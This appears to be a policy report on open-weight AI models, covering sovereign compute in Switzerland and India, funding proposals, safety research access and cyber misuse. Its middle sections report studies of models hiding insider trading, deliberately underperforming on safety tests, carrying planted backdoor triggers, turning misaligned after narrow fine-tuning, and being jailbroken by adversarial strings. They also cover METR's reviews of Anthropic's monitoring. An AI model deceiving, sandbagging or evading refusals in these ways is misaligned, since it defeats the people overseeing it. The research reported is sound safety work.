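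In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, treats the draft as a sign that China may be retreating from its long support for open weights. The draft's terms support that reading, because a foreign company could easily rent a Chinese model through its developer's API but might have to wait for a licence before running a new one itself. Foreign users would then depend on Chinese companies much as Anthropic's foreign customers depend on Anthropic.

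Chinese companies can still publish their models' weights. The commerce ministry expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, while the government was still collecting comments on the draft. Cheung and Wang expect a tiered system, in which companies could release basic models freely, would need a security review for frontier models, and would have to keep the most sensitive ones inside China. Under such a system, the best open-weight models would fall further behind the best closed ones, but companies would continue to release smaller open-weight models.

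Developers may also stop releasing open weights for commercial reasons. Alibaba has already kept its most advanced Qwen model for customers of its own cloud. According to Interconnected, Moonshot published its later Kimi models because the first, which was closed, attracted little interest. A company that opens its weights to become known has less reason to do so once it is famous, and Moonshot plans to go public. However, companies that sell cloud services or chips benefit from free models even if they earn nothing from the models themselves. Amazon's release of Ergo on 1 December shows that the supply of open models does not depend entirely on China.

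### What a downloaded copy protects

A copy of the weights keeps working if its developer closes, raises prices, changes the licence for later versions or comes under sanctions. It does not improve. According to Mozilla, which put the open models' lag at 4.4 months, the length of the tasks that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. If open releases stopped today and closed models kept the same pace, then after *t* months the best closed model could handle tasks longer than the old copy could by a factor of

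2^((4.4 + *t*) / 5.5)

The factor is about 8 after one year and 36 after two. A software company whose competitors use the latest closed models would soon have to rent one too. Users could slow the decline by training the old model further on their own data, but that would take compute.

The owner of an old copy also has to maintain it. If someone finds a way to trick the model into revealing private data, its developer may fix this only in a new version. Drivers and other software may eventually stop supporting an old design. These problems build up slowly, while a government order can take effect overnight.

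Protection also depends on where the model runs. The table compares someone outside the United States who rents a closed American model, someone who uses an open model through a host, and someone who has both the weights and the machines.

| Event | Closed model | Open model through a host | Own weights and machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier raises its price or withdraws the model | Must accept it or change models | Can move to another host | No effect |
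| US government bars foreigners from the service | Loses access | Can move to a host outside the United States | No effect |
| Developer stops publishing weights | No effect | Keeps the old model | Keeps the old model |
| US government stops chip exports to the user's country | No immediate effect | No immediate effect if the host is abroad | Cannot easily replace or add machines |

Owning the machines protects a country best against losing a service, but least against losing its supply of chips. A country worried about both could store the weights, keep some machines at home for essential services, and rent the rest from hosts in more than one country. It would probably still depend on Nvidia's chips, whether it bought them or rented them.

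## Open models on public compute: Switzerland, India and proposals for a global fund

A country needs computers as well as model weights if it wants an AI service that no foreign supplier can withdraw. Switzerland has trained an open model on a public supercomputer, and India subsidises computing time for its researchers and companies. Several groups have proposed international schemes for countries that cannot afford to do either.

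### How Switzerland built Apertus

Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025. It comes in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The developers publish the training data, code and intermediate versions as well as the weights, so Apertus is open source in the strict sense. They used only openly available data and left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI data collection, even if the text was collected before the opt-out. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, can also process images and audio, and has an optional mode for longer reasoning.

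Apertus was trained on Alps, a CSCS supercomputer with 10,752 Nvidia accelerators. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the main run for the larger model took about 6 million GPU-hours, not counting failures and other overheads. With overheads, it estimates that a repeat would take 90 days on 4,096 accelerators (38% of Alps), or 8.8 million GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, renting 6 to 8.8 million GPU-hours would cost $12–18 million. Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports some debate over how much public computing time the project gets.

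*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) compares Apertus with other models before post-training. The table gives average scores, in per cent, for the larger Apertus, OLMo 3 (another fully open model) and one of Alibaba's open-weight models.

| Tests | Apertus 1.5 70B | OLMo 3 32B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 47.3 | 51.5 | 67.7 |
| Reasoning, mathematics and code | 58.3 | 67.5 | 82.8 |
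| Multilingual tasks | 52.3 | 46.4 | 53.6 |

The larger Apertus nearly matches Qwen on multilingual tasks but is far behind on the rest, even though it has more than twice as many weights. The smaller Apertus slightly outscores Qwen3.5 9B on multilingual tasks, and after post-training it follows instructions better than any other model of its size in the comparison.

Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that builds services on Apertus, told Swissinfo that version 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. The best open-weight models trail them by only a few months. Apertus lagged partly because of the restriction on data, which Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, a national research programme, says affects the performance of any truly open-source model.

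Switzerland could have downloaded Qwen, a stronger model than Apertus, for free and run it on its Alps supercomputer. Training Apertus gave the country a model whose data anyone can inspect, better coverage of small languages such as Romansh, and engineers who know how to train a model. Those are reasonable things to spend public money on, but they don't provide access to the best available AI.

### Who runs Apertus and who uses it

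The 70-billion-weight model takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per weight, and Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B* suggests running it on four GPUs. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost about $70,000 a year. The 8-billion-weight model takes up 16 GB and can run on one gaming card.

Most people who try Apertus use it through a host. The official host outside Switzerland is Public AI, a nonprofit that offers a chat service and an API on Amazon's servers. Jourdan, Bailón Humpert and colleagues explain in *How Public AI delivers sovereign LLM inference on AWS and Intel* that research institutes seldom run services for the public, and that Public AI had few engineers and little time before the launch. Amazon's staff helped design the system and put it in the company's Zurich data centres, so that users' data would stay under Swiss jurisdiction. The larger Apertus model runs on GPUs and the smaller one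 on ordinary Intel processors.

So a public institution trained the model, but the model's main international service depends on one of the five largest owners of AI compute. Because the weights are open, Public AI could move to another cloud, and it already lists CSCS, the Swiss cloud company Exoscale and Australia's national computing centre among its partners. The Amazon and Intel employees who co-wrote the account had an interest in presenting the arrangement favourably.

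CSCS began its own service in July 2026, offering Apertus and a few other open-weight models to its users and, through them, to Swiss academics. It deducts the computing time from each project's allocation. The service gives researchers a publicly owned alternative to a commercial host, but it does not serve hospitals or companies in general.

By September 2026, people had downloaded Apertus more than 4 million times. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads its user community, knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 modified versions. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate official documents, including sensitive ones from its migration office. Bajour, a news site in Basel, runs it locally to search years of parliamentary transcripts (CSCS, 2026). Public AI has thousands of daily users, while OpenAI reported 500 million weekly ChatGPT users in mid-2025.

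The quality of Apertus's answers still limits its use. The Zurich agency Liip tested version 1.5 in a system that answers questions about the city and reported the results in *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model*. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the better answer to six questions and Apertus to two, with 12 ties. Version 1.0 had won three, lost nine and tied eight against an older OpenAI model. Liip had not used Apertus for any client by September, mainly because the model's answers departed too often from the sources it was given. Some errors came from the surrounding software, which in one case had retrieved an outdated population figure.

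### India's subsidised GPUs

India's programme provides computing power and lets many users decide how to use it. Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026), an account of a session at India's AI summit in February, reports a planned capacity of more than 38,000 GPUs. Running all year, these would supply about 333 million GPU-hours, enough to repeat the larger Apertus model's training run nearly 40 times.

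Private cloud companies own many of these chips. The government approves the companies and pays part of the rent, and in 2025 it advertised a subsidised price of about ₹65 (roughly $0.75) an hour. Sarvam AI, a start-up chosen to build an Indian language model, received one of the first big allocations, 4,096 H100s for six months. The Swiss used the same number of accelerators for Apertus, but for half as long.

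At the summit, Martin Tisné, founder of the public-interest AI organisation Current AI, warned of "white elephant" data centres that stand idle for lack of suitable data, models or local skills. India has a large software industry, so it faces less risk of this than most countries that might copy its approach.

India also wants to share resources abroad through Maitri, a platform on which countries could pool access to compute, data and models. Participation would be voluntary, and Maitri was still a proposal in February. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) had suggested a similar arrangement, in which Indian supercomputers would provide compute credits and host multilingual models for partner countries. It also recommended that governments at the summit commit to open-weight models.

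### A Gavi for compute

*Building a Global Alliance for Compute Power*, a draft from the Brazilian research institute ITS Rio, proposes an alliance modelled on Gavi, which buys vaccines. Governments, companies and foundations would pledge money for several years at a time. The alliance would buy compute for poorer countries, which would pay a growing share of the cost as their incomes rose. It would also set up regional hubs with technical staff and training. A board of governments, technology companies, researchers and civil society groups would run it.

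Fabro Steibel, who directs ITS Rio, described the division of work in Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025). One group would handle the money, a group of technical experts would specify what to buy, and a third group would decide how to share what was bought. The technical experts may come from companies that sell chips, so this division would stop them from also choosing who benefits.

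ITS Rio does not give a budget, but an estimate of demand in Africa allows a rough calculation. Shikoh Gitau, a Kenyan technology executive, told the Indian summit that Africa needs 2.5 million GPU-hours a year and has about 5% of that. At $2 an hour, the full amount would cost $5 million a year. Supplying it would take 285 GPUs running all year, less than 1% of India's planned capacity, and training the larger Apertus model took more than twice as many GPU-hours. The estimate therefore probably measures what today's researchers and start-ups could use, and is far below what a continent of more than a billion people would need if AI became part of ordinary work. But it suggests that a fund could meet the immediate need cheaply. Canada and Britain have already committed $10 million to a compute network, which would pay for two years of Africa's estimated need if all of it were spent on GPU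 time.

The comparison with Gavi is weaker on prices. Gavi buys over a third of the vaccines sold worldwide each year, according to Steibel, so manufacturers have good reason to offer it a discount. A compute alliance would be a tiny customer compared with Google or Microsoft. Ivy Lau-Schindewolf of OpenAI said at Steibel's session that rich countries are short of compute too. Small buyers could still get a better price from a cloud company by pooling their orders.

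ITS Rio also suggests "compute bonds". Gavi has raised money early by selling bonds backed by governments' long-term pledges. This makes sense for vaccines because a child protected now stays protected, but chips lose value within a few years, and the cost of a given level of AI capability falls several-fold a year. An alliance that borrowed for a decade to buy chips could still be repaying the debt after the chips were obsolete. Renting compute year by year would avoid this but leave the hubs dependent on the companies that own the machines.

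### Sharing resources, access or proceeds

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis's summary of a report by the research organisation GovAI, distinguishes three ways to help: buying compute, giving people cheaper access to finished systems, and giving countries part of the income from AI. The table adds rough costs, based on prices quoted for other purposes in previous sections.

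| What is shared | Examples | Who would control it | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development resources | Compute, training, datasets | The fund's board, then the users it selects | $5 million a year for 2.5 million GPU-hours |
| Access to AI systems | Lower prices in poorer countries, subsidised subscriptions | The company that runs the system, and its government | $0.7 million a year with a small open model, or $55 million with Kimi K3 |
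| Financial proceeds | A share of profits, a fund that owns AI companies' stock | Donors set the amount, and recipients may choose how to spend it | Whatever donors pledge |

The access costs assume that a million people each receive 10,000 output tokens a day, at $0.20 per million tokens for a small model and $15 for Kimi K3. Input tokens would add to the cost. The total depends heavily on how good a model people need.

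Sharing access is probably the easiest option to arrange, since companies already want more customers, but it leaves recipients dependent. Clare and colleagues note that a leading AI country could use that dependence to influence others, and that some of its officials might see this as an advantage. Sharing development resources gives recipients more independence, but could also spread dangerous capabilities and divert chips from frontier research. Sharing money is the most flexible option, though companies and governments may be unwilling to give it, and money does not by itself give a country any say over how AI develops.

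Open weights reduce the need to choose between resources and access. A fund could pay competing hosts to run an open model for a group of countries, and those countries could take over the hosting once they had the machines and staff.

Clare and colleagues raise the possibility that none of this is necessary, because people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models and API prices are falling. But download counts are a poor measure of how much people use the models.

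### Do countries that cannot train models depend on open weights?

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that most countries cannot train a frontier model, so open weights are one of their main routes to AI of their own. It cites a 2024 survey that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which had GPUs. China and the United States had 49 of the 101 cloud regions with GPUs. The paper also argues that if rich countries restricted open models, poorer ones would have to send their data to foreign companies or find models through unofficial channels.

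A country without GPUs can still rent a closed model for ordinary use. It needs open weights if it wants to keep data within its borders, protect itself against losing access, or modify the model.

Electricity is a bigger obstacle to training a model than to running one. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that training the larger Apertus model took 5 gigawatt-hours. Running a model on four accelerators of the same type all year would use about 0.02 gigawatt-hours before cooling, or 250 times less. A ministry could afford that much electricity, but it needs a reliable supply. Gitau ranks Nigeria first in Africa for compute demand but low on readiness for investment, partly because of its power system. Until that system improves, Nigerian users might do better to rent machines elsewhere.

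But renting compute abroad requires a good connection, and nearly 3 billion people are not online. A small open model has an advantage here because someone can download it once and use it offline on a laptop or phone. Shaun Seow, who heads a network of Asian philanthropists, objected at the Indian summit that delays of 50–100 milliseconds make it impractical to share compute between countries as far apart as India and Indonesia. Such delays are a problem for training across distant sites but hardly matter to someone waiting several seconds for a written answer. Laws that require data to stay in the country are a more serious barrier.

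The strongest evidence for the argument concerns language, although coverage is easy to overstate. The original Apertus was trained on text in 1,811 languages, but its developers used only 149 in post-training and tested 94. Training on many languages also did not make Apertus the best multilingual model. On Global-MMLU, a knowledge test in many languages, the larger Apertus 1.5 scored 59.3% before post-training, while Qwen3.5 27B scored 78.6%. Speech is harder still, and the larger Apertus made about 31 errors per 100 words when transcribing Ukrainian, although this was the best result among the models compared.

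With open weights, people who speak a language can improve a model in that language themselves. AI Singapore has adapted Apertus and other open models for Southeast Asian languages, and Nigeria has its own open multilingual model, N-ATLAS. A company selling a closed model may never find it worth the expense to support a language with few speakers, and customers can alter the model only as far as the company permits.

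Such work takes skilled staff, who are harder to supply than chips. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University report (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), lists expertise among the things an open licence does not supply. Switzerland has one of the world's fastest supercomputers, yet its Apertus model needed Amazon's engineers to help launch its international service. A health ministry with two programmers could leave the hosting to a regional hub or a commercial host, but it would still need someone to test the model in local languages and notice wrong answers.

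## What open weights give safety researchers

A health ministry can check a model for wrong answers by sending it questions through any host. Researchers usually need the weights to find out how the model arrives at those answers. Sending inputs and reading outputs is called black-box access, while white-box access also lets researchers see and change the calculation in between.

### What researchers do with the weights

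As a model processes text, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Unlike the weights, activations change with every token. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recorded activations in Llama 3.3 70B and used them to fit a probe, a simple formula that scores how deceptive an answer is. They tried the probe on cases where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught 95–99% of the deceptive answers. The team still considered the probe too unreliable to serve as a defence.

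Researchers can also change the activations while the model runs. The simplest method, steering, adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations at one layer:

new activations = old activations + *a* × *v*

Here *v* is a direction that researchers have linked to some behaviour, and *a* sets how strongly to push the model along it. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Oozeer and colleagues on a Qwen model with half a billion weights. The model had a planted "back door" that made it misbehave whenever a trigger appeared in the input. Steering reduced its response to the trigger almost to zero.

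Researchers can retrain open models to study how a behaviour can arise. In 2025 Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained small open models on narrow sets of harmful advice, such as bad medical answers. The models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights. Another group had discovered this effect a few months earlier in GPT-4o, using OpenAI's paid retraining service, so retraining doesn't always require the weights. But that service didn't let customers examine the retrained model's internal activations. Soligo and Turner had the weights, so they could study the activations directly, and they found that removing a single direction from them undid much of the harmful behaviour.

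Fourth, open weights let researchers repeat an experiment exactly. A closed model's owner may alter or retire it, and even an unchanged model can give different answers on a busy server. In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, sent the same prompt 1,000 times to Qwen3 235B with random word choice switched off, and got 80 different answers. The server processed requests in batches of varying size, which changed the order of its additions and therefore the rounding. Customers of a hosting company can't control which other requests are in their batch. After Thinking Machines rewrote the code so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were identical.

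Weights reveal little about how the developer trained the model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that 498 of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 had a model card, a document describing the model. But the cards often gave only general warnings without explaining how anyone had tested the model, and developers rarely disclosed in a standard form which other models had supplied training data or feedback. When a researcher finds that an open model refuses requests in an odd way, the model may have learned this from Claude or GPT. Only fully open projects, such as Pythia, OLMo and Apertus, let researchers trace a behaviour back through the training data and earlier versions of the model.

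### The hardware these experiments need

Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights. The table shows the estimated hardware needed for three kinds of work on it, assuming servers of eight H100s at $2 an hour per chip. Retraining every weight by the usual method takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the program stores the weight itself, its correction, and a running record of past corrections.

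| Work on Kimi K2 | Memory for the model | H100s | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running it at 8 bits per weight | 1 TB | 16 | $768 |
| Running it at 16 bits per weight | 2 TB | 32 | $1,536 |
| Retraining every weight | 16 TB | At least 200 | $9,600 |

Researchers can leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on, as Turner and colleagues did. This saves most of the computing resources that full retraining needs, but they still have to hold the whole model in memory.

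Recording activations creates a storage problem. Kimi K2 has 61 layers and passes 7,168 numbers per token from each layer to the next. At two bytes per number, one token produces

61 × 7,168 × 2 ≈ 870,000 bytes

A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so the record is roughly 200,000 times larger than the text. Records for a million tokens, or 1,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each, would fill 0.87 TB. Some methods for finding patterns in activations require a billion tokens, and those records would fill 870 TB, or 14 TB if the researcher kept only one layer.

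The amount of computation is small by comparison. Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion weights per token, and 16 H100s running at a fifth of their top speed could process a million tokens in about 20 seconds. A researcher with a machine large enough to hold the model would therefore leave it idle most of the time.

Few academics have such a machine. In 2024 Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions. Only 10% had access to H100s, and 66% rated their satisfaction with their computing resources at three or less out of five. The sample was small, and access has probably improved since, but models have also grown. An earlier survey of more than 400 AI researchers, published in 2023 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that a lack of skilled people was a bigger constraint than a lack of compute. Much research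 still doesn't need a frontier-sized model.

Researchers can download the largest open models, but Lambert's October 2026 list of the main open-weight models used in research suggests that they choose models that fit the hardware they have. The list includes the Llama and Qwen families, which have versions small enough for one GPU, but not Kimi or DeepSeek.

### The National Deep Inference Fabric

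The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets researchers share large models that are already loaded. Northeastern University runs it with the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois. NDIF's *The Fabric* explains that ordinary supercomputers handle large, separate jobs, whereas an experiment on a loaded model may take a fraction of a second. If each researcher had to load a private copy first, the machine would spend most of its time loading and waiting.

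Researchers write their experiments with NNsight, a free program built on the widely used AI toolkit PyTorch. They mark where in the model to read or change activations, and NNsight turns these instructions into a plan that can run on their own computer or on NDIF's. The server carries out the plan as the model runs and returns only the values the researcher asked to keep. This removes much of the storage problem, because a probe on the server can reduce each token's 870,000 bytes to a single score. A student can also test the code on a small model at home before running it on a large one. Researchers can run some experiments without programming on a web page called Workbench.

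In 2024 NDIF began a pilot with Llama 3.1 405B, which needs at least 11 H100s at its original precision. By 2026 the service was running on NCSA's Delta supercomputer, using H200s, which have 141 GB of memory each, and smaller A40s. Eight H200s have 1.13 TB in total, enough for Kimi K2 at eight bits with little to spare. Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 TB, so it would need at least 12 H200s and more than one server.

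The US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave Northeastern $9 million to build NDIF, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. At $2 an hour per accelerator, that would rent the 64 accelerators Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 for about eight years, leaving nothing for staff. NDIF can do more with the money because it uses supercomputers the NSF already supports. It also uses the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal programme that gives researchers computing time, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. GovCIO Media's *NSF Moves to Establish Permanent National AI Research Hub* reports that the NAIRR pilot has supported more than 500 research projects and 5,000 students.

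The service is free for research and teaching, but users need a US affiliation or a collaborator who has one. A safety researcher in Kenya without a US affiliation can install NNsight but needs such a collaborator to use the machines. Access also depends on which models are loaded. Argonne National Laboratory's shared service for ordinary inference offers roughly 35 models but keeps only about ten ready at a time, according to Globus' *New AI Inference Service Now Ready for Science at Argonne*. Requests for the others join a queue.

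NDIF could not offer white-box access to Claude or GPT without their owners' consent. Open weights let a university host a model and, with a modest grant, provide that access to many researchers who could not host it themselves.

### Do the findings apply to closed models?

Safety researchers who study open models often hope to learn about closed ones, which more people use. Some findings carry over. For example, the harmful effect of narrow retraining appeared in both GPT-4o and several families of open models, although it was stronger in GPT-4o than in the first open models tested.

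Attacks that researchers develop on open models can also work on closed ones, but their success can vary widely between companies' models. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used the weights of small open models to compose strings of text that overrode the models' refusals, then tried the strings on closed models. The strings worked in 66% of cases on Google's PaLM 2 and 2% on Anthropic's Claude 2.

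Upadhyay and colleagues argue that methods developed on small models transfer reliably to large ones. Oozeer and colleagues translated their steering direction from the Qwen model with half a billion weights to a larger Qwen and to a Llama model with 3 billion. The translated direction cut the response rate to the back door's trigger from nearly 100% to below 5%. Lee and colleagues moved steering directions from Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights to one with 8 billion, where they worked as well as directions found in the larger model. The two studies used less than $80 of GPU time.

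These results are encouraging, but 8 billion weights is less than 1% of a trillion, and all the models were open. Lee and colleagues also found that models of up to 70 billion weights represent tokens in similar ways, which makes transfer plausible at that size but doesn't test it. The paper overstates an OpenAI result, reporting that GPT-4 recovered over 90% of its performance on standard tests after learning from a small GPT-2 model's answers. The original study reported results close to those of GPT-3.5, a much weaker model.

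The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones, so differences in ability are a weaker reason than they were in 2023 to doubt that findings from open models apply to closed ones. But most white-box research uses much smaller models, and training methods differ between companies. If a mechanism appears in several unrelated open model families, it is reasonable to guess that a closed model has it too, but researchers would need to remeasure figures such as the probe's 95–99% detection rate on that model.

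### Small public versions of closed models

Upadhyay and colleagues want governments to require every company that releases a frontier model to publish a smaller "analog" within one to three months. The analog would have a similar design, use the same training data and objectives, and learn from the larger model's output. It would have 0.5–5% as many weights and a licence that permits research. Companies could keep the full model private, and the wide range would hide its exact size.

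For a closed model the size of Kimi K3, the rule would allow an analog with 14–140 billion weights. A university could run the smallest analog on one graphics card, but most universities would need help to run the largest.

The paper estimates a cost of $92,759 for an analog with 8 billion weights, including 5,700 GPU-hours for the main training run. That estimate is almost certainly too low if the analog must use all of the larger model's training data. The main run for Apertus, which has 70 billion weights, took about 6 million GPU-hours. A model with 8 billion weights would need about 8/70 as much computation on the same data, or roughly 690,000 GPU-hours, 120 times the paper's figure. That would cost $8.4 million at the paper's price of about $12.29 per GPU-hour, or $1.4 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Large companies could still afford it, but it would not be nearly free.

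The usefulness of analogs depends on the evidence for transfer. The proposal rests partly on its own team's experiments, since all four signatories, including Oozeer, worked at the AI company Martian. An analog would probably resemble its parent more closely than an unrelated Qwen model does, because it shares the parent's data and design. It might still lack behaviours that appear only in larger models or during long practice on difficult tasks. Someone would have to check important findings on the full model, and only the model's developer could do that or allow it.

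### What METR needed from Anthropic

Even a perfect analog would teach researchers little about how a company uses its own models or monitors them for misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims of their own. It covers Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a slightly more capable model that outsiders could not have tested because Anthropic used it only internally.

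On 20 October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published a review of that argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

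METR relied on Anthropic for its evidence, and Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and its comments led only to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions. The reviewers could criticise the company freely in this case, but they could not rerun its tests or look for evidence it had left out.

An earlier review shows why access to the underlying material matters. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, whose summary counted a missing answer as a "no". METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but accepted the conclusion, partly because it had run its own tests on the model.

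### Access for selected evaluators

Anthropic has since given METR more access. In 2023, Seger and colleagues recommended special access for researchers and auditors as a less risky alternative to publishing weights. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would have "employee-like access", because the company could not publish everything relevant to safety. Six METR employees received company equipment, office space and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

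Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for such arrangements. Outside testers have usually received only the finished model, shortly before release, when the company may already have used it internally for months. Risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Apollo had an interest in the idea because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself. Open weights share one of these limits, since a download normally contains only the finished model and would not have revealed problems that arose earlier in development.

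The first results of METR's deeper access came out on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of Anthropic's report and much other unpublished data.

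METR's companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Readers could not check most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying that it could help other AI developers. The agreement let METR disclose this and describe the gaps in general terms. Companies do not always redact this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from noted exceptions.

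Anthropic wants evaluators to be expert and financially independent, but it still decides whom to admit. It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture and was in early talks with Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. The clearest advantage of open weights is that others can repeat a test. Anyone with enough hardware can rerun the Llama probe, but if METR's six employees find a sign of deception inside a closed model, other scientists will have to trust their account.

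## Attackers and defenders: whose access a release changes

Anyone can download an open-weight model, including people who want to misuse it. The current debate about this is mostly about computer security, because a model that finds software flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them.

### Marginal risk

Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that an open model must be judged by its marginal risk, the harm its release adds beyond what people could do with existing substitutes. A spy agency that already has an equally good model gains nothing from the release, while an inexperienced thief may gain a great deal. Likewise, a release helps defenders only if they had nothing as good before.

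*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) turns this idea into a calculation for three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can get around a developer's refusal to publish by stealing the weights, buying access through intermediaries or using a foreign model. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get. The third group is scattered defenders, such as volunteers who maintain free software and organisations with small security teams.

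Suppose that a developer withholds a model, and that a group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate of *λ* per year. The chance that the group still has no substitute after *t* years is exp(−*λt*). Publishing the weights gives everyone the model, so by that date it has helped only those who would still be without one. If *q* is the model's usefulness to the group, the average gain is

gain from release = *q* × exp(−*λt*)

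Commey sets *λ* at 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so the attackers take about 13 months on average to find a substitute and the defenders about 17. If the model is equally useful to both, release adds 0.39*q* for the attackers after one year and 0.50*q* for the defenders, who gain more because they are slower to find a substitute. An opportunist who would never have found a substitute gains all of *q*.

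These figures do not show that release favours defence. The two kinds of attacker together gain 1.39*q*. If *q* is the same for all three groups, the two sides balance only when each unit of capability prevents about 2.8 times as much harm when used by defenders as it causes when used by attackers. The model may also be more useful for attack than for defence. At these rates, sophisticated attackers gain more than defenders after a year if the model is at least 29% more useful to them. In Commey's main example it is 16% more useful to them, so defenders remain slightly ahead.

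### Defenders who cannot use the model yet

The formula assumes that everyone can use the weights on the day of release. Commey also considers a version in which each group needs time to deploy the model. If defenders cannot deploy it by a given date, they gain nothing from the release by then. The table shows the gains for each group, including defenders who take 15 months to get machines and staff.

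| Time since release | Sophisticated attackers | Defenders, no delay | Defenders, 15-month delay | Opportunists with no substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.79*q* | 0.84*q* | 0 | *q* |
| 1 year | 0.39*q* | 0.50*q* | 0 | *q* |
| 2 years | 0.15*q* | 0.25*q* | 0.25*q* | *q* |

Commey gives Kimi K3 as an example of a model with such delays, but most defenders could rent it from a host, so a shortage of chips alone would rarely delay them by 15 months. Confidentiality rules, slow purchasing and a lack of trained staff are more likely to cause a delay that long.

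### Why no policy always wins

Commey uses the model to compare four policies: keeping control of access, giving selected defenders a head start before publishing, publishing at once with safeguards, and publishing with almost no restrictions. In the main example, the best policy is a head start of 1.72 years, narrowly ahead of publishing at once with safeguards. Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation because it is close to the model's two-year maximum.

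The ranking of policies changes with the assumptions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publishing at once with safeguards came first in 43.6%, a head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and nearly unrestricted release in 6.8%. When Commey allowed the assumptions to vary more widely, controlled access came first in 32.3%, almost as often as publishing with safeguards. These percentages depend on the chosen assumptions and are not probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access did best when opportunistic misuse was severe and sophisticated attackers were slow to find substitutes.

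Commey chose the rates for illustration and did not estimate them from data. The model also assumes that each group finds substitutes independently, but when a company publishes a strong open model, attackers, defenders and opportunists can all get it on the same day. Opportunists therefore gain from a particular release only until a similar model appears.

### How far open models trail in cybersecurity

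Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model for cybersecurity in October 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that it scored about as well on a cybersecurity index as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The index combines about fifteen sets of tests, most of which measure how well a model can build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a shorter average lag for general ability, four months in the first part of the year.

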